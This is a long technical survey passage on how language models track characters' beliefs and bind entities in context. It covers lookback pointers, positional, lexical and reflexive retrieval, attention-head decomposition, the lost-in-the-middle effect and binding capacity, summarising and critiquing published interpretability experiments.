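To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model constructs the pointer "second character, second container" at the final token, the colon after "Answer". The binding lookback matches this pointer with the address at "coffee" and returns "second drink". This ordering ID then becomes the pointer for the answer lookback, which returns the word "coffee".

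A question about Bob and the cup produces the pointer "first character, second container", which matches neither address. The published pseudocode has no rule for this case, so the account does not fully explain how the model arrives at "unknown".

### A swap that produces a third answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues tested each step with interchange interventions on 80 pairs of stories. The table gives the predicted effect of each swap and the layers where the model showed it. The original answer is "coffee" throughout.

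| Activations replaced | What the replacement changes | Predicted answer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers, with the drinks frozen | The source of the pointer | beer | 20–34 |
| Both drinks | The addresses and ordering IDs at the drinks | beer | 33–38 |
| Final token | The pointer for the answer lookback | beer | 34–52 |
| Final token | The answer itself | tea | after 56 |

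The last two rows come from the same swap at different depths. In the second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with another drink. The question is again about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the final colon into the original run.

After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the final token holds the word. From layer 34 to layer 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is the wrong drink in the original story and doesn't appear in the second. The copied activations therefore can't have held the word "tea", and if they had held only the names "Carla" and "cup", the model would still have answered "coffee". The result makes sense if they referred to the first item, because the first drink in the original story is beer. Damage could produce errors, but it would be unlikely to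 produce this one so reliably.

The swap doesn't show exactly which reference the final token holds. The first character always handles the first container and the first drink, so "first drink" and "first character, first container" both lead to beer. The claim that the model performs two lookbacks instead of one therefore needs support from the other swaps.

To swap the drinks' ordering IDs, the experiment uses a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order. Replacing the model's representation of "beer" with the one from that story keeps the word the same but gives it the ordering IDs of the second sentence. When "coffee" is replaced in the same way, Carla's pointer leads to beer instead of coffee. The swap worked best in layers 33 to 38, which is consistent with the idea that the drinks hold the addresses by then.

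The swap also changes the address that the answer lookback uses, so according to the algorithm it should keep working until about layer 52. But its effect is strongest much earlier, which suggests that the account of the second lookback is missing something.

As a control in the experiment on the characters and containers, the researchers replaced the activations at these words with those from a story that mentions them in reverse order. If the model can recompute the activations at the drinks, the addresses and the pointer both change, so they still match and the answer should stay the same. If the researchers freeze the activations at the drinks, only the pointer changes, and the answer should become "beer". Both predictions were correct. This is good evidence for the central claim that the model makes two copies of one reference, because we would not expect a merely disruptive edit to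 become harmless when more of the network can respond to it.

Further swaps showed that the pointer's ordering IDs travel from the story to the names of the character and container in the question, and reach the final token by layer 34. The researchers also trained masks, as in the Llama-7B research, to find a smaller subspace for each kind of information. Swapping only this subspace at the final token had the same effect as swapping the whole vector.

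### When one character can see the other

In a second version of the task, the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob now knows that the cup contains coffee. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues propose that the model marks the sentence about who can see whom with a visibility ID. The model keeps one copy of the ID in that sentence as an address and passes another to later tokens as a pointer. The visibility lookback then retrieves information about the observed character and adds it to what the observing character knows.

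They started with a story in which Bob can't see Carla, so that the answer is "unknown", and copied in activations from a version in which he can. Replacing the activations in the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink in layers 10 to 23. Replacing those in the question and at the answer position had the same effect after layer 31. Neither replacement worked by itself between layers 24 and 31. Replacing both sets together worked from layer 10 onwards.

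According to the researchers, the gap occurs because replacing one set of activations in those layers changes the address or the pointer but not both. The two then no longer match, so the lookback fails. They conclude that the model retrieves the payload between layers 24 and 31.

This evidence is weaker than the "beer" result. The two sets of tokens together include everything from the visibility sentence to the end of the prompt, so replacing both replaces almost everything that depends on visibility, which would change the answer under nearly any hypothesis. A gap could also appear if the model copied the information forward gradually over several layers without using a pointer. The experiment shows where and when visibility information matters, but a lookback is only one possible explanation.

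The payload is also uncertain. The researchers stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then restored its access one layer at a time. Performance fell, especially when they blocked both the first visibility sentence and the story sentence about the observed character. They suspect that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, which the model could use to find that character's drink. But with only two characters, the observed character is always the other one, so the payload could just as well be a simpler signal that Bob knows about both containers.

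### Other models and less uniform stories

Most of the models that Prakash, Shapira and colleagues considered could not do the task reliably. Gemma-3-27B answered 53% of questions correctly without visibility statements and 39% with them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 95% without them but 72% with them. Only three models exceeded 80% in both cases: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The swaps gave similar results in all three, though the researchers looked for the smaller subspaces only in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

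They also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, whose stories are more varied and include false beliefs. The pointer for the answer lookback appeared in layers 33 to 51 and the answer itself after layer 59, close to the figures for CausalToM. The visibility swaps showed a similar pattern, with a gap between layers 17 and 26. But the subspaces that held this information differed between the two datasets. The model may follow the same procedure in both, but a subspace found with one set of templates may be useless for reading or editing beliefs elsewhere. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat every experiment on BigToM.

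With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could answer questions when the story did not state who could see whom, and the swaps in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct again indicated binding and answer lookbacks. None of the models could answer consistently when the story included that information, so the visibility lookback has not been tested with more than two characters.

The way the researchers chose the 80 cases is a bigger problem than the sample size. If a swap works in all 80 cases, the true failure rate is probably below 4%. But the researchers selected models for high accuracy and used only stories that the model had answered correctly. The results therefore describe how capable models succeed on these templates and don't explain why models fail on harder stories.

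Pointers also appear in tasks that don't involve belief. Oh and Demberg gave Gemma 2 9B a text in which two boxes swap their contents, and replaced the attention pattern of one group of heads with the pattern from a text whose answer was in a different place. The logit of the object at that place in the original text rose by 6.79. In a control, the texts had different objects but the answer was in the same place, and the logit of the other text's object rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore seem to determine the place from which the model retrieves the answer rather than the word it retrieves.

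*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a similar sequence in a model that processes images and text. Patching transferred a pointer in layers 22 to 28 and the answer letter itself from layer 30 onward.

### Beliefs that a text states and beliefs that a model infers

Researchers had found information about beliefs in activations before anyone described the lookback. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* reported in 2024 that simple probes could read different characters' beliefs, and that editing these representations greatly changed performance. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, found that larger and fine-tuned models represent other people's beliefs better. They also found, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that changes to the prompt, even ones that shouldn't matter, disturb these representations,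 while the representation of what is actually true stays fairly stable.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) study how a model keeps a character's belief separate from reality. One of their texts states that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red. The model has to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". In other texts, the model has to infer a belief from what a character saw. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it.

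Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues examined, to find a subspace that controls each kind of answer. In the base models, a subspace trained on one kind of belief, stated or inferred, had 74–97% as much control over the other kind as over the kind it was trained on. The models therefore seem to store the believed colour in much the same way whether the belief is stated or inferred. The two kinds of belief still depend on different information. When they changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 99% of the time. Adding a sentence about what Anna saw did not change the answer about her stated belief.

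Steele and colleagues conclude that a lookback is necessary only when a model has to infer a belief. That is plausible, but their evidence for the lookback comes from changing the text, which shows that visibility matters but not how the model uses it. They acknowledge that they have not located this step in the activations.

Their finding about reality is better supported. The subspace that controls the believed colour also controls the real one, so it doesn't determine which of the two the model outputs. That choice happens at the end of the query, in what Steele and colleagues call a router. To test this, they took a neutral query, "The cup is", which the models usually complete with the real colour. They then inserted a small part of the activations from a text about someone's belief that a different object has a different colour.

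In every case, the model switched to the colour Anna believes the cup to be, rather than the other object's colour. As with the "beer" answer in CausalToM, this answer matches neither the original answer nor the one in the text that supplied the activations. The inserted part must therefore have carried something like "report the belief" rather than a colour. A separate router does the same for reporting reality.

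Makelov and colleagues' objection applies here, because a search for effective directions can find a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues addressed this by removing the routers without inserting anything. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on beliefs and from 100% to 2% on reality. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore appears to rely on these directions, at least for the small set of templates in the study.

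For beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, they found preliminary signs that the model stores the colour in the same place but uses a different router. They tested each of these points in only one model. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) points out that the depth of nesting doesn't show how many separate events a model has to track, so accuracy on questions about nested beliefs can't establish how models answer them.

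### The same heads for beliefs, photographs and code

A photograph can also be out of date, such as a picture of a food truck taken before its owner moved it. A variable in a program can be out of date in the same way. If `a` is a Python list, `b = a.copy()` makes `b` a separate list, so later changes to `a` don't affect it. After `b = a`, however, both names refer to the same list, so a change to `a` also changes `b`.

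Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, used these parallels to test whether models have special machinery for beliefs. They patched every attention head in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models that Prakash, Shapira and colleagues had studied. The heads that responded to whether a belief had diverged from the current state of the world were mainly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that retrieved the answer were in layers 36 to 46. The heads' effects were similar in the three tasks. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects of divergence in the belief task correlated at 0.76 with those in the photograph task and at 0.90 with those in the code task.

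Similar heads could still carry different signals. To test this, Sahin and colleagues calculated the average difference between diverged and non-diverged cases in each task. They then added each task's difference to the outputs of 22 divergence heads in every task. The table shows how far this shifted the model's preference towards the other answer, relative to the shift produced by the difference from the same task.

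| Source of the difference | Belief questions | Photograph questions | Code questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The signal from photographs worked as well on beliefs as the signal from beliefs did. Transfer between code and photographs was much weaker, so the tasks seem to share only part of the signal.

Sahin and colleagues also removed the divergence signal just before the retrieval heads. In stories with a false belief, these heads normally attend to the old location, but without the signal they attended more to the current one. The divergence signal may therefore select the old or the current value, and the lookback may then find the word by matching the pointer to the address. However, Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that with only two locations, a pointer is hard to distinguish from a general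 bias towards one of them.

They found no heads that handle only beliefs, but did not rule them out. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo models, which help distinguish general knowledge, a person's own beliefs and beliefs attributed to someone else. That task does not require tracking events, so the two results may be compatible.

### Does this amount to theory of mind?

Whether tracking characters' beliefs counts as theory of mind depends on what "theory of mind" means. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes between matching people's answers and matching the computation behind them. It illustrates the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal or child sees its reflection with a red dot on its forehead and shows self-recognition by touching the dot. A robot programmed to raise its arm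 to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself, but its success would not show that the test is invalid for children.

Evidence on how well language models answer false-belief questions is mixed and depends heavily on the model. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Small changes to a task can make models fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Ullman in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a character would believe the label, but often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent.

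*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models on stories from a 2023 study of false beliefs. Fourteen responded reliably to what a character knew, and the best model was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. The main comparison included no model larger than about 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how well the strongest current models do.

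The lookback experiments examine how the models compute their answers. They are evidence against the models merely repeating memorised stories, because inserting activations from one story into another changed the answer predictably. Two features of CausalToM limit what the experiments can show about theory of mind. The prompt explains how characters form beliefs, so the model only has to apply the rule. Also, nobody changes a container's contents after filling it, so a character may not know the contents but never has a false belief about them. The BigToM results and the later studies cover false beliefs, but in less detail.

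Sahin and colleagues' results suggest that the models succeed by using general mechanisms for tracking outdated information. In people, by contrast, a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, which many researchers take as evidence of specialised mechanisms. Relying on general mechanisms need not be evidence against theory of mind in a model, unless theory of mind has to be a separate faculty. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models use shared mechanisms to reason about mental states and to work out what speakers mean. The paper treats this reuse as a point in the models' favour, since it is what one would expect if they represented mental states in a form that serves many tasks.

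A stricter definition of theory of mind requires a theory of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with two matching sets of problems. In one, a character chooses between a nearby box and a distant basket that may contain fruit the character likes, and in the other, between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. GPT-4o's predictions resembled human judgements in both sets, but its predictions in one correlated only moderately with those in the other (0.48). Its inferences about beliefs were much more consistent (0.78) than its inferences about desires (0.18).

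The test assumes that a long wait should matter exactly as much as a walk across a room, which a coherent theory of mind does not require. Muchovej and colleagues also ran it in November 2024, on a model far weaker than current ones. Still, the test covers how a model combines a character's belief with a desire to predict an action, which the lookback experiments leave out. Lookbacks explain only how a model finds what the character believes.

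Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models cannot have a theory of mind, because theory of mind is a causal theory and language models cannot learn causal relations. The second premise is the disputed one, and experiments on lookbacks don't test it, because they reveal causes inside the model rather than what the model has learned about causes in the world.

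Other critics doubt that internal mechanisms can settle whether a model tracks beliefs. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider any mapping of circuits onto beliefs and desires too fragile unless it is grounded in behaviour. *Position* (2024) argues that the relevant behaviour is how well a model adapts to a partner, rather than how well it answers questions about one. In simple games, models that predicted their partner well sometimes played badly, and others played well despite poor predictions.

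## Retrieval by position, by content and by direct pointer

The lookbacks that Prakash, Shapira and colleagues found use an item's position in the story as a pointer, but their stories had only two or three characters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave models lists of up to 20 entity groups and found that position alone predicts the answer well only near the start and end of a long list. In the middle, models also use the identity of the item in the question and a direct pointer to the answer.

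Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report in *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities* that the models' accuracy stayed above 98% as the lists grew, even though the longer lists changed how the models found the answer.

### What each mechanism stores

Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model is asked what Tim loves. With the positional mechanism, the last token holds the number of Tim's group, 4, and the model returns the food or drink in the fourth group. With the lexical mechanism, the last token holds the name "Tim", and the model returns whatever is bound to Tim. With the reflexive mechanism, the last token holds a pointer to the word "tea", and the model follows it.

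The reflexive mechanism helps when the question is who loves tea. "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text and information flows only from left to right, so the activations at "Tim" can't record that Tim goes with tea. A search for the item bound to tea would therefore find no match there. The positional mechanism doesn't have this problem, because the model can already count Tim as the fourth name. The reflexive mechanism looks redundant when the question is what Tim loves, because a model that can point to "tea" seems to have answered it already.

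The model can get around the problem by copying a pointer to "Tim" into the position of "tea" when it reads that word. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model attends to the earlier "tea" and retrieves the pointer. It then passes the pointer to the last token's position and uses it there to attend to "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the mechanism reflexive because the pointer originates at the word it points to.

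### One swap with three possible results

To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers used pairs of texts for which each mechanism would lead to a different answer. In the example's second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers ran the model on this text and copied the last token's residual stream vector into the run on the first text, where the correct answer is "tea".

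| Mechanism | What the copied vector would hold | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Group 2 | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the information needed for retrieval builds up at the last token in layers 16 to 18. For each model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the last layer before the swap began to carry over the finished answer. This layer differed between models but was the same for every task.

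### Results with twenty groups

Most of the tests used groups of three items, such as "John performed rock music on the piano". Each question gave two of the items and asked for the third. With 20 such groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined Gemma's answer when the copied group number was near the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers.

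Many of the other answers in the middle matched none of the three predictions. These answers clustered around the group that the positional mechanism picked out and became rarer with distance from it, so the model still had approximate information about position. If the copied number was 10, for example, the model might name an item from group 9 or 11.

The rest of the answers came from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Most of these came from the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last item in its clause, and from the reflexive mechanism when it was the first. When the answer was in the middle, the model used both, since one of the items in the question comes before the answer and the other after it. We would expect this pattern from left-to-right attention.

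The positional mechanism raises the logits of a whole neighbourhood of groups, while the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the logit of a single item. The mechanisms also affect each other. When the lexical and positional mechanisms selected nearby groups, the lexical peak grew and the positional one shrank, but when the lexical and reflexive mechanisms selected nearby groups, the lexical peak shrank.

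In ordinary text, the three mechanisms never disagree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism select the same item as the stronger of the other two, the model consistently gave that item. This helps explain the model's high accuracy, since a rough position and a precise match are together enough to identify the right item.

To find out why position becomes less precise, the researchers trained probes to read a group's number from the activations. The probes easily identified the first and last groups, but the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the researchers padded shorter lists with irrelevant sentences until they were as long as a list of 20 groups. This barely changed the results, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text, at least at this scale.

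### A pointer or the answer itself

In this example, the reflexive pointer would lead to "pie", which is also the correct answer to the second text. If the model outputs "pie" after the swap, the copied vector may have contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues resolved this by replacing "pie" in the second text with "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the first. If the vector held the answer, the model should output "cod". If it held a pointer, the pointer would have no match in the first text. Gemma 2 2B did not output the absent word on questions whose answer comes first in its clause.

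A model might also avoid any answer that the text doesn't mention. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the swap one layer later, when the model had already retrieved the answer. The model then gave the absent word, so it wasn't avoiding such answers. A similar test supports the lexical mechanism. When the name in the second question didn't occur in the first text, the model used position instead and often named an item from a nearby group.

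The copied pointer still leads to "pie" even though the word belongs to the second group in one text and the third in the other, so the pointer also can't be a record of the word's position. The pointer must contain something about the word's identity, in a form that attention can use to find the word but that the model can't yet output.

The researchers also stopped the last token from attending to the item named in the question in layers 11 to 16, and accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. It fell to 8% when they blocked attention to the token after that item as well. The information needed for retrieval therefore reaches the last token mainly through the question.

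They then blocked attention from the item in the question to the list. For questions that depend on the reflexive mechanism, blocking attention in layers 8 to 12 to the item's earlier mention and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions that can use the lexical mechanism, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the item in the question could not attend to any item in the list. The account predicts this difference because the reflexive mechanism has to fetch a pointer from the list first, while the lexical mechanism needs only the word in the question.

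### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a causal model that predicts the score of each candidate answer. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. The candidate in group *i* gets the score

$$
Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.
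$$

The first term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on group $i_P$. The other two are one-hot terms, which add to the score of one group and leave the rest unchanged. The lexical and reflexive weights depend on which group the mechanism picks. The width of the bell curve depends on the place in a list of *n* groups:

$$
\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma.
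$$

This example uses invented numbers to show how the width determines which mechanism prevails. In the swap with Ann and Tim, $i_P = 2$, $i_L = 1$ and $i_R = 3$. The positional weight is 5, the lexical weight is 1.5 and the reflexive weight is 0.3. The table gives each candidate's score, followed by its softmax probability.

| Width σ | ale (lexical) | jam (positional) | pie (reflexive) | tea |
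|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.72 (3.6%) | 4.99 (94.7%) | 0.52 (1.1%) | 0.00 (0.6%) |
| 1.0 | 2.71 (53.3%) | 1.99 (26.1%) | 1.51 (16.0%) | 0.27 (4.6%) |

With a narrow curve, the positional answer is clearly the most likely. The area under the curve is always 1, so a wider curve has a lower peak and higher values at neighbouring positions. Here that is enough to make "ale" the most likely answer, although none of the weights have changed.

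To fit the real weights, the researchers ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices in lists of 20 groups. They averaged the resulting probabilities over the 20 candidates and used 70% of the combinations for fitting. They measured the fit on held-out combinations by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task by the answer's position in its clause.

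| Causal model | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with position as a single point | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
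| Position only, as a single point | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. The prevailing view, according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, is a causal model that puts all its probability on the group at the copied position. That model averages 0.44, below the 0.5 for giving every group the same probability, because a confident prediction of the wrong group scores badly.

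The contrast between 0.95 and 0.44 makes position look like a somewhat worse explanation than it is. A formula that uses position alone but allows it to be imprecise averages about 0.76, so much of the older account's failure comes from treating position as exact. The other mechanisms are still necessary, because the fit falls to 0.69 without the reflexive one when the answer comes first, and to 0.75 without the lexical one when the answer comes last.

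The formula also simply adds the three terms, although in the measured logits they strengthen or weaken each other. This simplification seems to reduce the fit only slightly. When the researchers replaced the bell curve with the positional scores measured in the model, the fit rose only to between 0.96 and 0.98. However, these figures are averages over many texts, so a similarity of 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

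### Other models and other texts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same overall pattern in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and tested Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on ten tasks. The tasks included descriptions of people filling glasses, descriptions of scientists adding chemicals to containers, and Python dictionaries that store names and countries. The results stayed the same when each clause in a list used one of twelve wordings at random, such as "is stored in" or "ended up in".

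The balance between the mechanisms varies. In the Qwen2.5 family, the positional mechanism became more effective as models grew. In Qwen2.5 7B, a bell curve for position alone gave a similarity of 0.78 to 0.86 on the music task. Removing the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first reduced the fit from 0.94 to 0.86, a much smaller drop than in Gemma.

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) applied the same intervention to three generations of Qwen models and to their versions that also process images. They divided the strength of the lexical mechanism by the strength of the positional mechanism.

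| Generation | Text-only model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The vision-language models rely more on the lexical mechanism and are also better at finding facts in long texts. In one test, the text states who lives in which city and who likes which food, and the model must say where the person who likes a certain food lives. Qwen3 was right 48.2% of the time on average, and its vision-language version 63.5%. The two versions of Qwen2 scored almost the same (30.6% and 30.8%), even though their ratios differed. Three pairs of models can't show that the lexical mechanism causes the better performance, but the results are consistent with it.

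### Filler text and the middle of long documents

Most real text doesn't list facts with nothing between them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote 1,000 filler sentences with nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", and put up to 500 tokens of them between neighbouring groups. In the longest version, the input to Gemma 2 2B contained about 10,000 tokens of filler and 20 groups of objects and boxes.

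Adding filler text hardly changed the balance of mechanisms at first, even when it made the text ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and a larger share of answers came from the positional mechanism or from groups near the one it picked. Positional information also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, almost none remained for the first half of the list, except for the very first group, while the second half kept more.

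The researchers suggest that this could explain the lost-in-the-middle effect, which *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes as a significant drop in accuracy when the information a model needs is near the middle of a very long text. If the lexical mechanism weakens and position is imprecise, the model may no longer be able to tell the right item from its neighbours.

The proposal is plausible, but the filler experiment covers only one small model and one task. It also measures which mechanism the model follows when the mechanisms conflict, and doesn't show that the same imbalance causes mistakes on ordinary questions. The shape of the effect matches only partly, because positional information disappears from most of the first half of the text, not just the centre.

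The lost-in-the-middle effect varies with the model and its training. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a small test of Gemma 3 4B on 40 real questions with Wikipedia passages. The model was right 52.5% of the time when the relevant passage came first and 32.5% to 40.0% of the time at the other positions tested, a difference of only five to eight answers. In Hunyuan-A13B, a larger model, *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found weaker retrieval in texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens when the relevant passage was 30% to 80% of the way through. Further training on long texts substantially reduced the problem.

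*Lost in the Middle* instead explains the effect as an adaptation to the demands that training places on memory. Some training text rewards remembering what the model has just read, and some rewards remembering information from long before. The researchers base this explanation on models they trained from scratch on both kinds of task, which developed the effect. The account based on binding could also be right, since training could produce the effect by shaping the mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe.

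A third explanation concerns the rotations that RoPE applies to queries and keys. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) classify attention heads by how their attention changes when two parts of a text swap places. A head acts positionally if each place keeps its share of the attention after the swap, for example 70% for one and 30% for the other. It acts symbolically if the shares move with the words, which corresponds roughly to lexical retrieval. Only a head that spreads its attention evenly can do both, and Urrutia and colleagues prove a general version of this.

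On a binding task with 256 names and colours, Gemma 2 2B had mostly positional heads in its early layers and more symbolic heads in its later ones. Symbolic behaviour was associated with the slowest rotations in the model's rotary position embeddings, and positional behaviour with faster ones.

Urrutia and colleagues then trained a one-head transformer to return the symbol at a given place in a list. With only rotations that were too slow for the task, accuracy fell most in the middle of the list. Slow rotation gives neighbouring places similar scores, and an item in the middle has close neighbours on two sides rather than one. When the model had to find an item by its content and the rotations were too fast, accuracy was worst at the ends.

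On this account, the lost-in-the-middle effect would come from positional retrieval. But *The Position Curse* (2026) points out that the standard tests identify the requested information by its content, never by its position (as in "the third passage"). The account could still hold if models use position internally to answer questions about content. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show that models do this for short statements in lists, but it is not yet known whether they do it for whole passages in real documents.

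### Separating order from identity inside attention heads

The swaps described so far replace the whole vector at the last token, so they don't show how an attention head combines order with identity. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for order and identity in the head's queries and keys to find out which parts of these vectors produce the attention score.

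Their method compares pairs of queries **q** and keys **k** that match in one feature, such as order, with pairs that don't. For each kind of pair, they multiply every component of the query by every component of the key and average the resulting matrices. They then subtract one average from the other:

$$
\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^{\top} \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^{\top} \mid \text{no match}\right].
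$$

For example, suppose that queries and keys each have two components, one for order and one for identity, and that each component is randomly 1 or −1. The product of the two order components is always 1 when the order matches and always −1 when it doesn't. The products that involve identity average to zero in both cases. The subtraction therefore isolates order, leaving 2 in the cell for order and 0 in the other three.

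In a real head, order and identity don't occupy separate components. Lee and colleagues therefore apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in the query space and the key space that contribute most to ΔC. They keep enough directions to account for 99% of ΔC's squared size. In tests on small attention heads trained on artificial data with two known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for each feature as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, the features shared dimensions and the count was wrong.

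They then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, using texts in which nine objects are in nine boxes and the model must name the box that holds a given object. In Llama, they selected nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. They took the query from the last token and the keys from the box labels.

To isolate order, they always asked about the same object but shuffled the list, and compared the correct box with the others. This limits the influence of the object's identity but doesn't remove it, because the correct box is always the one bound to that object. Testing the result on objects they hadn't used to find it reduces this concern. To isolate identity, they compared each text with a copy that named a different object, such as "the pen is in box Z" instead of "the jam is in box Z". The object's place in the list stayed the same, so only its identity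 changed.

Order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. These numbers levelled off once the texts contained enough objects. With only two or three dimensions for order, a head may represent neighbouring places in a long list close together, which could contribute to the imprecision that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, though Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

To find out whether the heads use these subspaces, they exchanged the relevant part of two keys, one from the correct box and one from another box chosen at random. If *P* is the projection onto a subspace, the new key for the correct box is

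$$
\tilde{\mathbf{k}}_{\text{correct}} = \mathbf{k}_{\text{correct}} + P\left(\mathbf{k}_{\text{other}} - \mathbf{k}_{\text{correct}}\right),
$$

and the other key changes in the opposite direction. Exchanging only the order part or only the identity part moved some of the attention to the wrong box. Exchanging both moved most of it. Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions had a negligible effect. Single heads therefore combine both kinds of information, which fits the additive formula of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

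The same decomposition can explain an individual attention score. The score before the softmax is linear in the query, so it splits exactly into a part from order, a part from identity and a remainder. In one published example, identity contributed more than order, though this may only be because it has more dimensions. The order part also added to the score of one wrong box, and the identity part added to the score of another. Such errors can be hard to see in the final attention weights, because the softmax shrinks the smaller scores.

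The split can favor order, because the method removes order first and so credits it with anything the two subspaces share. Part of the score remains unexplained. The reflexive mechanism may account for it, but Lee and colleagues did not try to isolate that mechanism.

Lee and colleagues' method can find only features that a researcher has thought to look for. A related method, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, explains attention scores through pairs of features already identified in the model's activations. Finding those features requires training, which Lee and colleagues' method avoids. But they measured how their interventions affected where a head attends, not what the model answers, so the evidence that order and identity determine the answer still comes mainly from the swaps at the last token.

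## How many bindings a model can hold

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied retrieval from lists of up to 20 entity groups, but some models start making mistakes after three or four. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared 30 open models in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* to find out how many bindings each can hold and what the number depends on.

### Measuring capacity

Each of their texts lists *K* bindings, which pair an entity with a one-token duty. The list is followed by *D* tokens of unrelated filler and then a question about one of the entities ("The task for X is:"). The answer counts as correct if the right duty has the highest logit of all the duties in the pool. A random choice from the pool would be right 4.0% of the time.

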